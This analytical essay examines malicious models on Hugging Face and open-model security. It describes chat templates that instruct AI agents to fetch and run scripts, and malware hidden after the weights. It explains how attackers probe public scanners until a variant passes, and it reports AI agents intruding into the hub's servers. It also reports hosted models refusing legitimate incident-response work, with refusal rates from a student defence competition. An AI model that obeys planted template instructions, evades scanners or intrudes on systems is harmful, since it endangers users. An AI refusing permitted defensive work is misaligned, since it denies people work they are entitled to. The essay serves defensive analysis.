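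After the 2024 breach of Spaces, Hugging Face revoked tokens that might have been exposed and notified the affected users, according to TechRadar's *Hugging Face reveals "unauthorized access" to AI model hosting platform*. This is another example of how a hub can help defenders, since revoking a token centrally protects its owner even if they never read the notification.

But a hub can respond to an attack only after somebody notices it. The agents spent a weekend inside the servers before Hugging Face shut them out, and it published its notice three days after that. Many busy people with old accounts will not have followed its advice to replace their access tokens. If the agents had altered a model, Hugging Face could have quickly restored the original on its own servers, but not on the machines of users who had downloaded the altered version.

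The case for hubs is therefore stronger on repair than on prevention. A hub probably gets a fault fixed sooner once someone discovers it, but an undetected breach can reach far more people than it would on a small site. Developers could reduce that danger, and still keep the benefit of central repair, by publishing cryptographic hashes of their models somewhere the hub doesn't control. An intruder would then have to alter both the model on the hub and the hash published elsewhere to fool anyone who checked.

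## How many malicious models have been found

Researchers who have searched Hugging Face for malicious models report anywhere from none to more than 50,000, mostly because they count different things. Some count every file that could run code, while others count only files that someone seems to have published as an attack.

These counts are mainly evidence of how many attacks were attempted. They give a minimum for the number of malicious repositories online at a given time, but very little evidence of how often attacks succeed.

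### Malspark's scan of November 2026

Malspark reported five malicious models from Düzgün's 26 November 2026 scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. By the next day the five had 2,428 downloads.

The checks covered far fewer files than the total suggests. Düzgün looked for chat templates with harmful instructions, and for data placed after the end of a model's weights, where loading software never reads. The published method describes these checks only for GGUF files, which were in 226,310 of the repositories. According to Local Model Watch's Japanese summary, *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), the scan fetched only the beginning and end of these files and analysed 572,184 templates without running them. The number of templates is less than a third of the 1.8 million GGUF files that Fogel and colleagues counted, perhaps because many files have no template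 or the scan read only some files in each repository.

Düzgün then reviewed the results by hand and left out security tests and research samples, so "malicious" meant a GGUF file with a harmful template or a hidden program that looked like a real attack. That was one researcher's judgement, but *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Hugging Face soon disabled all five repositories for breaking its content policy.

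Two accounts published the five models. One, Mir2k, offered two "uncensored" models, altered to refuse fewer requests, and these had 1,488 and 458 downloads. Both files hid a Windows program that could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency. The program started only if a user ran the command in the model's replies.

The other account, timdedid, published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, with 271, 136 and 75 downloads. When a user typed a common phrase, the template inserted an instruction for any AI agent running the model to fetch and run a script. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

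Five malicious models in 3,273,389 repositories is about 1.5 per million. Düzgün's checks could assess only the 226,310 GGUF repositories, so the more meaningful rate is five in 226,310, or about 22 per million.

Both rates are lower bounds. The scan couldn't detect a backdoor trained into a model's weights, or data hidden among the weights, as Düzgün did in laboratory tests. It also left out attacks that don't use GGUF. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that installed remote-control malware when loaded. Ali's *Malicious ML Model Report* (May 2026) describes a pickle model that looked for sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged that model as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

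### Earlier searches of GGUF files

Hugging Face did a similar search in May 2024, after researchers disclosed the flaw that let chat templates run code. Its *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024) covers more than 116,000 GGUF models, about 40% of which had a template. The company ran the templates in a sandbox and searched them for suspicious text. About 70 looked suspicious, but only one, a researcher's demonstration, was dangerous. Because the company was searching for code, it would probably have missed harmful instructions in plain English.

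By January 2026 the hub listed 156,838 GGUF models. In *Trust at Inference Time*, a study for the software company Splunk, Hodgkinson reduced their templates to about 50 worth reading and found none malicious. The study treated a template as concerning if it differed from the one shown on the repository's page, particularly if it added undisclosed instructions. Merging the templates made them practical to read but may have hidden a rare malicious one, since Fogel and colleagues found 3,130 distinct templates on the hub.

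*Canary*, a web page about an auditing tool of the same name, reports 24 "malicious templates" in about 185,000 models. This is about 130 per million, six times Malspark's rate. Twenty of the templates could run code in software that lacked proper protection, and four changed the model's answers. The tool's newer documentation, *c4nary*, reports 28 in 192,032 repositories and describes all 28 as consistent with tests or research. Malspark's definition excludes such cases, which would make the newer count zero.

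The Canary audit could also have missed real attacks. Its developers analysed 137,698 templates and counted only the tool's most serious alerts. The tool gives that alert for a hidden instruction only if the instruction depends on a trigger in the user's message. Mir2k's template added its instruction to every conversation, so it would probably have received only a lesser warning. In earlier tests, the tool gave such warnings for 0.29% of models. At that rate, about 400 of these templates would receive one, too many to treat as attacks without reading them.

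| Search | GGUF repositories | Counted as dangerous | Found | Per million | Excluding tests and research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, May 2024 | Over 116,000 | Templates that run code | 1 | About 9 | 0 |
| Hodgkinson, January 2026 | 156,838 | Templates with harmful hidden instructions | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *c4nary*, newer count | 192,032 | Templates that run code or hide triggered instructions | 28 | 146 | 0 |
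| Düzgün, November 2026 | 226,310 | Harmful templates or hidden programs | 5 | 22 | 5 |

The last column might suggest that attackers began to use GGUF files only in November 2026, but Hugging Face may also have removed earlier malicious files before anyone counted them. The upload dates fit either explanation. The attackers had uploaded all five of Malspark's models within the previous week, and the scan should have found some older attacks of the same kind if they had still been online.

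### What a one-day count misses

The number of malicious models online on any day is roughly the number uploaded per day multiplied by the average number of days each stays up. The same count can therefore result from many models that are removed quickly or a few that stay up for a long time.

Known malicious models have stayed online for very different lengths of time. The fake Qwen2 model found in March 2026 had been online for three days when halaali198 found and reported it. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) reports that two models ReversingLabs found in early 2025 had apparently gone unnoticed for more than eight months. Five malicious models online at once would imply about 600 uploads a year if such models typically last three days, but about eight a year if they last eight months. Five models from two accounts are too few to support either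 estimate, but the real number of attempts could be very far from five.

The Malspark count also depended on when the scan was run. Mir2k's templates were harmless until that day, 26 November, so a search of templates a day earlier would have found only the three timdedid models. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories, some named after models that users were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B. These may have been meant for later attacks, but they contained nothing malicious to count.

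Other attackers were active on the hub that same week. Hugging Face had disabled the AI agent's fake Llama and Mistral models two days before Malspark's scan, and most of the fake Roblox cheats appeared after it, on 29 and 30 November. TechRadar reports that JFrog learned of an earlier wave of the cheat campaign, from around 25 November, partly by finding a link to a deleted Hugging Face page. Most of the cheat pages were Spaces, which the scan didn't cover because it looked only at model repositories.

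Harmful content can also stay on the hub for many months, although the pages in this example weren't supply-chain attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishers Abuse Hugging Face's AI Site Builder to Spoof Big Brands* describes 42 fake login pages that the security company Aikido found in Spaces in October 2026, 23 of them more than a year old.

### Why a flagged model need not be malicious

The largest numbers come from Protect AI, a security company that works with Hugging Face to scan the hub's models. According to The Next Web (2026), Protect AI examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them.

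The four million are probably scans of model versions, since Nguyen and colleagues describe 4 million scans of 1.4 million repositories by April 2025. Dividing 51,700 by the number of repositories instead of the number of scans raises the rate from 1.3% to 3.7%.

Nguyen and colleagues took their 16,977 flagged models from Protect AI's database in January 2026. That is about a third of 51,700, perhaps because the larger figure includes models that were only suspicious. Even 16,977 out of 1.4 million repositories is about 12,000 flagged models per million, more than 500 times Malspark's rate for GGUF repositories.

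A flag usually means that a file could be dangerous, even if nobody meant harm. For example, Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT GGUF 101*, the database's explanation of one GGUF flag, describes a potential risk that arises when software runs a chat template outside a sandbox, so the same file may be dangerous only in some programs.

Some flags are scanner errors. *Models Are Codes* (2024) introduced MalHug, a detection system for both models and datasets. To avoid these errors, MalHug traces how data moves through the code instead of matching function names. The GGUF searches didn't cover datasets, so they can't show how common malicious datasets are.

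Two of the most used models on the flagged list look harmless. One is Hugging Face's test file. The other is YOLO11, which its developer, Ultralytics, published. Other people have made 100 fine-tuned versions of it. Most of the false alarms that Qin and colleagues found were also for versions of YOLO.

Even when a model does something harmful, its publisher's intentions may be unclear. In early 2024, JFrog found about 100 models on Hugging Face that performed hidden, unwanted actions when loaded. It considered only 10 "truly malicious" and thought most of the rest were harmless demonstrations, according to *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024). The best-known flagged model opened a reverse shell but seemed to come from a South Korean research network, so *Some Models Pose Security Risk* suggests security researchers may have made it.

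JFrog argues that genuine demonstrations usually avoid causing harm, so a working reverse shell would be a sign of bad intent. That is a sensible rule for counting malicious models, though it doesn't establish who published a particular one. The publisher's motive matters less to the person who loads the model, because even a careless researcher's reverse shell gives somebody else access to the machine.

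Ordinary users can raise false alarms. In *Illegal or restricted content*, a user named Lionhearrtt reported a 44-byte GGUF file as suspicious, then withdrew the complaint after learning that the file was a labelled demonstration of a software bug.

### Flagged models in other people's code

The 3,757 flagged models that Nguyen and colleagues found named on GitHub, 22.1% of their list, appear at 21,313 places in 5,040 code repositories.

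Many of these mentions don't involve an application that uses the model. For closer study, the researchers kept only Python files that weren't tests, which left 1,156 files from 817 of the original 5,040 repositories (16%). Some of the excluded files may still load flagged models, so 817 is too low a count of the projects at risk, while 5,040 is probably too high.

In this smaller collection, developers often passed a flagged model's name straight to a function that downloads or loads it. Some also turned on trust_remote_code in the same line. None of the recurring patterns included a check of who made the model or whether its files were safe.

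Few of these projects seem to have their own defences, which suggests that an attack is likely to take effect once somebody has chosen a malicious model. The evidence doesn't show how many projects use a malicious model, since nobody knows what share of the 3,757 models is malicious.

Fine-tuned versions can spread the problem. Nguyen and colleagues found that only four of the 24 models derived from the small sentiment classifier had moved to safetensors, while the others kept the older format. Most of them had no scan result, so a search limited to flagged models would miss them.

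### Downloads, infections and victims

The figure of more than 2,400 victims in Düzgün's title is a download count. Hugging Face doesn't count people, and Düzgün accepts that the number of affected users could be lower. Repeat and automated downloads can inflate the total, as can faked downloads, which HiddenLayer suspects in the Privacy Filter case.

Total downloads of the five models rose from 1,502 on the day of the scan to 2,428 the next day and 2,807 by the time Hugging Face removed them. Some of the last 379 downloads may have come from researchers who wanted samples after Düzgün published the names.

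The timing of the downloads makes the likely number of victims even smaller. At least 1,020 of Mir2k's 1,946 downloads came before Düzgün first recorded the total on 26 November. The attacker had added the trigger only that day, so many of those users probably received a model that never showed them the command. Users who did see the command still had to run it for the attack to work.

The number of victims could even exceed the download count. Cornelißen found an exact copy of a timdedid model on Ollama, another service for distributing models (*Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, 2026). The copy had 173 downloads there and was still available on 29 November. A company could also download a model once and share it with hundreds of employees.

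The five models nevertheless attracted more downloads than most. Three of them passed 200 within about a week, which most models on the hub have never done. Unless most of the downloads were automated, these attackers were unusually good at getting people to download their models.

Much of the victims formula still has to be filled with guesses:

| Term | Available data | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
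| Attempts and p(published) | A minimum number of malicious repositories online | Uploads that the hub blocked or removed, and attacks nobody detected |
| p(chosen) | Download counts | How many downloads came from people |
| p(takes effect) | Laboratory tests and code that loads flagged models without checks | How often malicious files run on real users' machines |
| p(unnoticed) | Lifetimes of a few known attacks, from days to months | Attacks that nobody has found |
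| p(survives removal) | A copy on Ollama, and flagged models still named in code | Whether anyone still runs the malicious copies |

None of these counts includes a confirmed victim. Cornelißen notes that the number of computers the five models infected is unknown. Victims may never realise that a model was responsible, especially if the malware copied their passwords without any visible effect, and companies that do realise may prefer not to publicise it.

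The cryptocurrency mined in the fake Qwen2 campaign is still the best evidence of real victims. A search of GGUF files would have missed the campaign's most popular repository.

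## Whether outside inspection stops attacks

Researchers have very little firm evidence that malicious models have harmed people, and defenders of open hubs can credit inspection for this. When anyone can examine the files, they argue, somebody usually spots an attack early. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) argues more generally that transparency has repeatedly proved more secure than obscurity. The foundation is not neutral, since it hosts large open-source projects and published the piece when it joined an industry alliance whose members include Hugging Face and Nvidia. The foundation also concedes that "Openness alone does not guarantee trust."

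Outside inspection makes attacks less successful only if outsiders can examine everything that matters, enough of them do so, they find attacks before many people fall victim, and their findings lead to removal and lasting repair. The evidence on these conditions is about the chance that an attempt succeeds, mainly at the steps where an attack has to go unnoticed and survive removal.

### What outsiders can examine

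Much of a repository, including its configuration files, custom code and chat templates, is text that anyone can read. Anyone who reads a template can recognise an instruction hidden in it, according to Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation*. The company thinks the real obstacle is that people don't yet treat templates as code that matters for security. Software can also check a file's structure. The header of a GGUF file gives the exact point where the weights end, so a tool can find a program hidden after that point without running anything. Düzgün notes that the safetensors loader refuses to open a file with extra data after the weights.

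Weights are much harder to inspect than source code. Source code is a series of instructions, so a reviewer can follow a password through it to see whether the program sends it anywhere. Training produces weights by adjusting billions of numbers, and there may be no small group of them that a reviewer could identify as making the model steal a password. A reviewer who finds malicious code can delete it and leave the rest of the program alone, but removing a suspected backdoor from a model usually means retraining it, which may not work. Egashira and colleagues also built models that misbehaved only after compression, so reviewers who test only the uncompressed weights may miss an attack.

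CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has applied lessons from open-source software to open models. In a 2024 statement for the agency, *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, Cable and Black separated harms that the person running a model intends, such as a cyberattack, from harms that this person wants to avoid. They expected openness to help with the second kind, which includes supply-chain attacks. A developer could train a model on public data, in a way that others can verify, and so give outsiders some confidence that it has no backdoor. Cable and Black also urged hubs to work towards the security principles that npm, PyPI and three other software registries were putting into practice. But without the training data, they wrote, users have "only a limited ability to understand, verify, or mitigate" a model's vulnerabilities.

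In guidance released in July 2026, CISA rates open-source software as no more or less risky than other software, but with the advantage that agencies can assess the code themselves, according to CyberScoop. But if a model's developer withholds the training data or details of the training process, CISA recommends treating the system as proprietary software with incomplete provenance, according to Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026). About three-fifths of Hugging Face downloads in 2025 went to models without disclosed training data, so the lessons of open-source software apply to the readable files in those repositories but only weakly to the weights.

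Some of the material that matters in an attack isn't public. *js-logger-pack Operator Turns Hugging Face into a Malware CDN and Exfiltration Backend* (Satou, 2026) describes a criminal who kept stolen data in private Hugging Face datasets, which outsiders can't open. The fake Privacy Filter fetched its commands from another website, so a reviewer who read every file in the repository would not have seen the malware. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that a repository's page can display a clean template while the download contains a different one.

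### Who actually looks

A component is only as trustworthy as the scrutiny it actually gets. The Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson makes this point about open-source software in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. Testing is boring, and volunteers mostly fix the faults that annoy them, so an enemy government may study an obscure part of a program far more closely than its users do.

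Most of the scrutiny on Hugging Face comes from security companies and their automated tools. Cisco has committed to scanning every public file on the hub. JFrog and Protect AI also run scanners there. Protect AI uses reports from a community of bounty hunters as well, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Protect AI.

Hugging Face's malware scanner may not check every file. The hub's *Malware Scanning* page says it does, but Cornelißen, also citing the hub's documentation, wrote in November 2026 that it checks only files under 2 GB. If Cornelißen is right, many language models are too big for it. A model with 9 billion parameters, like one of the two in which attackers hid a Windows program that month, usually takes up more than 2 GB even after compression. Antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alert on the files in that campaign, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned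 AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

Users also have a reason to leave the checking to others, because everyone benefits when one person examines a model and reports a problem. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's analysis of systems whose security depends on everyone's combined effort. People in such systems do less than is best for the group, although security still improves as more of them take part.

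A few people with good tools can probably inspect more of a hub than thousands of casual readers, so the number of volunteers may matter less than it used to. Düzgün searched the whole hub for harmful GGUF files, and Hodgkinson cut the templates of about 157,000 models down to a set that one person could read. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Aikido started from one notebook containing a fake login screen, then used an AI agent to help find 42 phishing pages in Hugging Face's Spaces.

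### How quickly outsiders find attacks

The table lists documented cases in which someone used Hugging Face to cause harm. In three of them (the js-logger-pack malware, the fake login pages and the game cheats), the hub only stored or displayed malicious material, so they aren't supply-chain attacks through a model or dataset, but they still show how fast outsiders notice bad content. The last row, the July 2026 intrusion, is included for contrast because Hugging Face detected it itself.

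| Case | Found by | Time from publication to discovery | Time from discovery to removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten "truly malicious" models, early 2024 | JFrog | Unknown | Unknown |
| Two models with damaged pickles, January 2025 | ReversingLabs | Over 8 months | Under 24 hours after the report |
| Fake Qwen2 with a reverse shell, March 2026 | halaali198 | 3 days | Unknown |
| Files for the js-logger-pack malware, April 2026 | SafeDep, then JFrog | Unknown | Unknown |
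| Six imitations of popular models, April 2026 | HiddenLayer | About 13 days | Unknown |
| Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter, May 2026 | HiddenLayer | Probably under a day | Under a day |
| Fake Qwen2 models that mined cryptocurrency, from September 2026 | Pluto Security | Unknown | Unknown |
| 42 fake login pages, October 2026 | Aikido | Over 6 months for 39 of them | Up to 13 days |
| An AI agent's fake Llama and Mistral models, November 2026 | JFrog | Apparently the same day | The same day |
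| Five harmful GGUF models, November 2026 | Düzgün | Under a week | 1 to 3 days |
| 3,501 fake game-cheat pages, November 2026 | JFrog | Under a week | Under a week |
| Intrusion into the hub's servers, July 2026 | Hugging Face | Within 2½ days of entry | Intruders shut out after about 2½ days |

Outsiders found all the malicious uploads in the table, and in six of the eight cases with a known discovery time, they took less than two weeks. The table overstates how well open inspection works, because it omits attacks that nobody has found and recent attacks can't have long discovery times yet. For example, someone may have uploaded another malicious model in November 2026 that outsiders will find only next summer. Until then, the table will include only the November uploads that were found quickly.

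Outside inspection depends a lot on luck. HiddenLayer found the six imitations from April by following the accounts that had promoted the fake Privacy Filter. If that model had not reached the top of the trending list, the six might have stayed up much longer.

It's also unclear how many of these discoveries depended on a hub open to everyone. JFrog has a partnership with Hugging Face and could inspect a closed catalogue on similar terms. Düzgün is a better example of what open inspection adds, since an outsider with no such partnership could search every model repository and publish the results.

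How much harm early discovery prevents depends on when the downloads happen. If people download a malicious model at a steady rate, finding it after three days instead of eight months cuts the number of downloads by a factor of about 80. But an attacker who pushes a model up the trending list gets most of the downloads in the first hours, so even discovery within a day comes too late for many victims.

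Discovery doesn't stop the downloads either. According to 黃, the five GGUF models had 2,428 downloads on 27 November, the day Düzgün published the findings, and 2,807 by the time they were removed. About 13.5% of the downloads came after the warning, though some were probably by researchers collecting samples.

### Removal and repair

A hub can remove a repository within hours of a report, but a scanner's warning doesn't lead to removal by itself. When a scanner marks a file as unsafe, Hugging Face warns users and advises the repository's owner to delete the file. This advice helps honest publishers correct mistakes, but it doesn't stop an owner who uploaded the file as an attack.

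Removal also leaves existing copies in place. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models have "no undo button" because people can keep copying the weights indefinitely. They are worried about the misuse of genuine models, but the same is true of malicious ones.

Some attackers plan for their pages to be removed. According to TechRadar, the people behind the fake game cheats ran at least three waves, letting old pages disappear as new ones went up. When one wave is taken down, such a group loses a few days of traffic. To do lasting damage, defenders would have to fix whatever makes the next wave easy to launch.

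Outside reports sometimes lead to lasting repairs. After ReversingLabs reported the damaged pickles, Hugging Face changed its scanner to handle them, which protected users from any later attacker using the same trick. However, when Pillar Security warned about poisoned chat templates in July 2025, Hugging Face answered that users were responsible for vetting models. Outsiders had done what the argument for openness requires of them, but no repair followed. Sixteen months later, Düzgün found criminals using the technique on the hub.

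The Next Web judges that the problem of malicious models has grown since 2024. But the hub has also grown enormously since then, so there could be more malicious models even if each one is less likely to succeed.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and "many eyes"

The theory behind open inspection dates to at least 1883, when the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that the designer of a cipher should assume the enemy knows how it works. Security should depend only on the key, which users can change if the enemy learns it. A secret design is a weaker defence because replacing it means replacing the whole system.

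Safetensors follows this principle well because its safety doesn't depend on secrecy. A scanner that relies on a list of forbidden functions follows it poorly, because an attacker who reads the list can see which functions are missing.

The claim that publishing a design makes it safer goes beyond Kerckhoffs's principle. It is usually credited to the programmer Eric Raymond, whose version Anderson quotes as "to many eyes, all bugs are shallow". The idea is that a bug which baffles one reader will be obvious to another, so a program with enough readers won't keep its bugs for long. The obvious objection is that attackers can look for bugs too.

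### Anderson's symmetry argument

Anderson's *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) argues that, under certain assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. It starts from a model of how software becomes more reliable through testing.

Suppose that a program has many bugs and that a random test has a probability εᵢ of triggering bug number i. After t tests, the chance that nobody has yet triggered that bug is about e^(−εᵢt). The program's chance of failing the next test, E, is the sum over all the bugs of the chance that the bug is still there times the chance that the test triggers it:

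E = Σ εᵢ e^(−εᵢt) ≈ K/t

If there are roughly as many bugs in each tenfold range of rarity, the failure rate after t tests is K/t, where K is a constant that depends on the quality of the original code. Doubling the amount of testing therefore halves the failure rate. Most failures come from bugs that show up about once in t tests, because testers have already removed the bugs that are easy to trigger, and very rare bugs hardly ever cause a failure.

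Now suppose that closing the source code makes every bug λ times harder to find. Take K = 1, t = 10,000 tests and λ = 5. (Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software.)

| Who can read the code | Defenders' effective tests | Attacker's chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Defenders only | 10,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Neither side | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

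When neither side can read the code, the defenders' 10,000 tests are only as effective as 2,000 tests on readable code, so more bugs remain. The attacker's attempts are also only a fifth as effective, which cancels out the advantage of having more bugs to find.

In the middle row, staff can read the code and attackers can't, which is what a closed company hopes for. Anderson objects that a few dozen employees do much less testing than the tens of thousands of outsiders who try a large product before its release without having the code. That objection is probably weaker today, because a company can run many AI agents on its own code.

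Anderson's symmetry result assumes that there are enough bugs for statistics to work, that the bugs are independent and alike, that people discover them at random, and that somebody fixes each one as soon as it comes to light. Anderson didn't claim that real systems are symmetrical. The result helps show where to look for an advantage. Anderson compares it to a theorem in economics that several kinds of auction should raise the same revenue. In practice, because of small differences in the rules for selling mobile phone spectrum, the British and Danish governments raised huge sums and the Dutch and Austrian governments raised very little.

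### Which conditions hold on a model hub

Anderson's argument is about accidental flaws, which attackers and defenders both have to find. It applies fairly directly to loading libraries and scanners. With a malicious upload, the attacker already knows where the harmful part is, so only defenders benefit from opening the file to inspection. This is a better theoretical case for open inspection of models than any in the debate about source code, but it applies only to harm that inspectors can recognise.

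| Anderson's assumption | Flaws in loaders and scanners | Malicious uploads |
|---|---|---|
| Many independent flaws | Many, but often related | Often batches from one attacker |
| Random discovery | No, people choose where to look | No, attackers choose where to hide |
| Immediate repair | No, fixes take weeks and users update slowly | No, removal can take days and copies remain |
| Few new flaws | No, the software keeps changing | No, about 6,600 repositories arrive each day |

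Where there are many rare flaws, the attacker has the advantage. Anderson gives the extreme example of a program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker needs only one bug and will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who works for a million hours will remove about 1,000 bugs, with roughly a 0.1% chance that the attacker's bug is among them. Pickle scanners are at a similar disadvantage, because they have to recognise every dangerous function while an attacker needs just one that they miss.

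When many bugs have the same cause, one repair may remove them all, as a switch from pickle to safetensors does. But a shared weakness can also leave a whole class of products open to attack at once. Anderson describes the processors that banks used to protect cash-machine PINs, which few outsiders examined for about 20 years. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective. Several loading libraries have had faults in how they handle configuration files, so more such faults probably remain.

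Attackers can learn from a published flaw and use it against anyone who hasn't updated. When Anderson was writing, most network attacks used flaws that already had a fix. The security researcher Eric Rescorla concluded that disclosing and fixing a flaw can do more harm than good if the program has so many others that the fix hardly makes it safer, while unpatched copies become trivial to attack. On a hub, this worry applies to flaws in software that runs on users' machines. It applies much less to a malicious repository, because the hub can remove it for everyone who hasn't downloaded it yet.

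The constant arrival of new repositories matters most when judging the many-eyes claim. In Anderson's formula, safety comes from t, the testing done so far. A popular model that people have pinned and studied for two years has a large t, but a new repository starts at zero, however much inspection the rest of the hub has had. Outside inspection therefore protects users of old, popular versions far better than it protects users of new ones.

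Two of Anderson's other points favour openness. Hostile testers find more flaws than evaluators paid by the vendor, and an open hub lets them work without permission. Vendors also prefer to keep flaws quiet, and may do little about them until someone threatens to publish. Anderson's team once gave a vendor nine months' notice before publication, and the company spent all of it arguing about which department was to blame.

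### Public scanners as a test bench

The strongest objection to open inspection is that attackers can use it to prepare. Hugging Face scans files whenever a repository changes and shows the result on the page, usually within minutes. It also shows results from outside scanners, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog. An attacker can upload a harmless-looking test file, see which scanners flag it, alter it and try again before approaching any victim.

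An attacker can get past a scanner that stops most attacks by trying many versions. Suppose a scanner stops nine in ten versions of an attack, and each version has an independent chance of passing. An attacker who tries 20 versions has an 88% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.9²⁰), and needs to publish only that one. These figures are invented, but researchers who designed attacks around particular scanners have had similar success.

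Real attackers seem to prepare. The two damaged-pickle models looked like trial runs. Nine of the 13 repositories that an AI agent created in November were tests, although that doesn't prove the agent was studying the scanners. Düzgün found that the two models with a hidden Windows program concealed it in different ways. One method defeats scanners that read only the last part of a file, and the other defeats scanners that look for known signatures. Some of the phishers in Aikido's sample had asked for pages that security scanners wouldn't see.

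Hiding the verdicts would not stop attackers from testing their files, because PickleScan is open source and they can run it privately. It would mostly deprive honest users of a warning. Attackers who test on a public hub also risk exposure, because defenders can find the test files. ReversingLabs found some, and Hugging Face repaired the scanner before anyone is known to have used the technique in a serious campaign.

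A hub would do better to publish the verdicts and also run some checks whose rules it keeps private and changes often. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle as long as the private rules work like a key, which the hub can easily replace once attackers have worked it out. The hub could run those checks again some days after an upload, or when a repository becomes popular, so that an attacker learns less from quickly passing on the first day. The drawback is that outsiders can't check private rules for mistakes, and an honest publisher may not learn why the hub blocked a file.

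## Open-weight models in incident response

After a break-in, a company has to work out what the intruder did before it can repair the damage. Hugging Face used an open-weight model for this in July 2026, and supporters of openness now cite the case as evidence that open models favour defenders. The case mainly concerns how much harm an attack does after it succeeds, and is weak evidence about how many attacks begin or how many succeed.

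### What responders need from a model

Responders work mostly from logs, the records that servers keep of commands, logins and network connections. They pick out the intruder's actions from everyone else's, put them in order, and list every password or key the intruder could have seen. They use the order of events to trace the fault that let the intruder in. The list needs to be complete because a stolen password or key works until somebody cancels it, so missing one can let the intruder back in after the clean-up.

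The July intruders left about 17,600 recorded actions. At one minute per action, a single analyst would need about 290 hours to read them all. The agents had also compressed and scrambled much of what they sent. According to noze, an ordinary search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the exposed secrets that investigators found after decoding the traffic.

A language model can read records like these quickly and write the small programs needed to decode them. It can also overlook an event or invent one, so people still have to check its important findings against the original logs.

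### What GLM-5.2 did in July 2026

Hugging Face first gave its logs to hosted models, which run on the provider's machines. The logs contained working attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' guardrails (refusals and filters for requests considered dangerous) blocked them. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, and that they refused much of the work.

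The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. According to Hugging Face, agents built on the model went through the full log of more than 17,000 events, rebuilt the timeline, listed the credentials the intruders had touched and separated real damage from decoys. noze adds that the team used GLM-5.2 to work out how the intruders had scrambled their files and to build a tool for browsing the results.

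Hugging Face says this took hours when it would usually take days. That is the company's estimate, not a timed comparison, but it's plausible given how much there was to read.

### Analysis, not detection or containment

Many news reports gave GLM-5.2 a larger role. *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (Shen, 2026) credited the model with containment in its headline, and Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* did so more strongly. Forlini (2026) wrote in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that the company had used the model to detect the attack.

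In its written account, Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the analysis. A monitoring system detected the intrusion. That system uses a language model to sort security alerts, but the company doesn't name the model. People contained the intrusion, with steps that included cutting off the intruders' network access and replacing stolen credentials.

Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, told CNBC that the team had contained the attack "very quickly using this model", referring to GLM-5.2. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* compared that remark with the detailed reports published in August and concluded that the company had mostly used the model after the attack. It also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who read those reports closely and found no evidence that open models had significantly helped with defence in real time.

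Patel doubts that Hugging Face ended the attack and says that something at OpenAI stopped the agents. According to noze's summary, the last recorded action came after Hugging Face's security team had cut network access. The two accounts disagree about who stopped the agents, but GLM-5.2 didn't stop them in either.

Jernite's remark is easier to defend if "contain" includes keeping an intruder from coming back. Responders can't cancel a stolen key they don't know about, and the model helped them find the keys.

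### The argument for open weights

Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that responders can't have their tools refusing to examine malicious files during an incident, and that open models let the team work "without asking anyone's permission". Delangue argues more broadly that attackers already use agents and ignore guardrails, so defenders need the same capabilities, and that open source is the fastest way to provide them.

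The Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group with more than a hundred founding members, makes a similar case in NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. In its founding statement, the alliance says defenders need advanced models they can inspect, adapt and run themselves, and warns governments that blanket restrictions on open models would weaken defence. It accepts that people can misuse open models and that the world needs closed ones too. It repeats the claim that GLM-5.2 helped contain the intrusion.

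Hugging Face and Nvidia both have money at stake. Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing open models, and Nvidia, which is buying Hugging Face, sells the chips people need to run them. The alliance's other members include security companies that sell tools for checking models. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, are not listed as founders. These interests are a reason to check each premise of the argument, though they don't make it wrong.

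The argument that open weights favour defenders has two parts. The first is that guardrails on hosted models block real defensive work, while attackers face no such limit. The second is that running a model locally keeps secrets in-house.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, drew a different conclusion from the case, arguing that American companies should stop limiting their models on tasks that Chinese models handle. This would require loosening guardrails but not publishing weights. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

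### How often guardrails block defenders

The best measurements come from a student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,390 requests that the defending teams made to language models. All were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. This figure includes vague answers that avoided the useful details.

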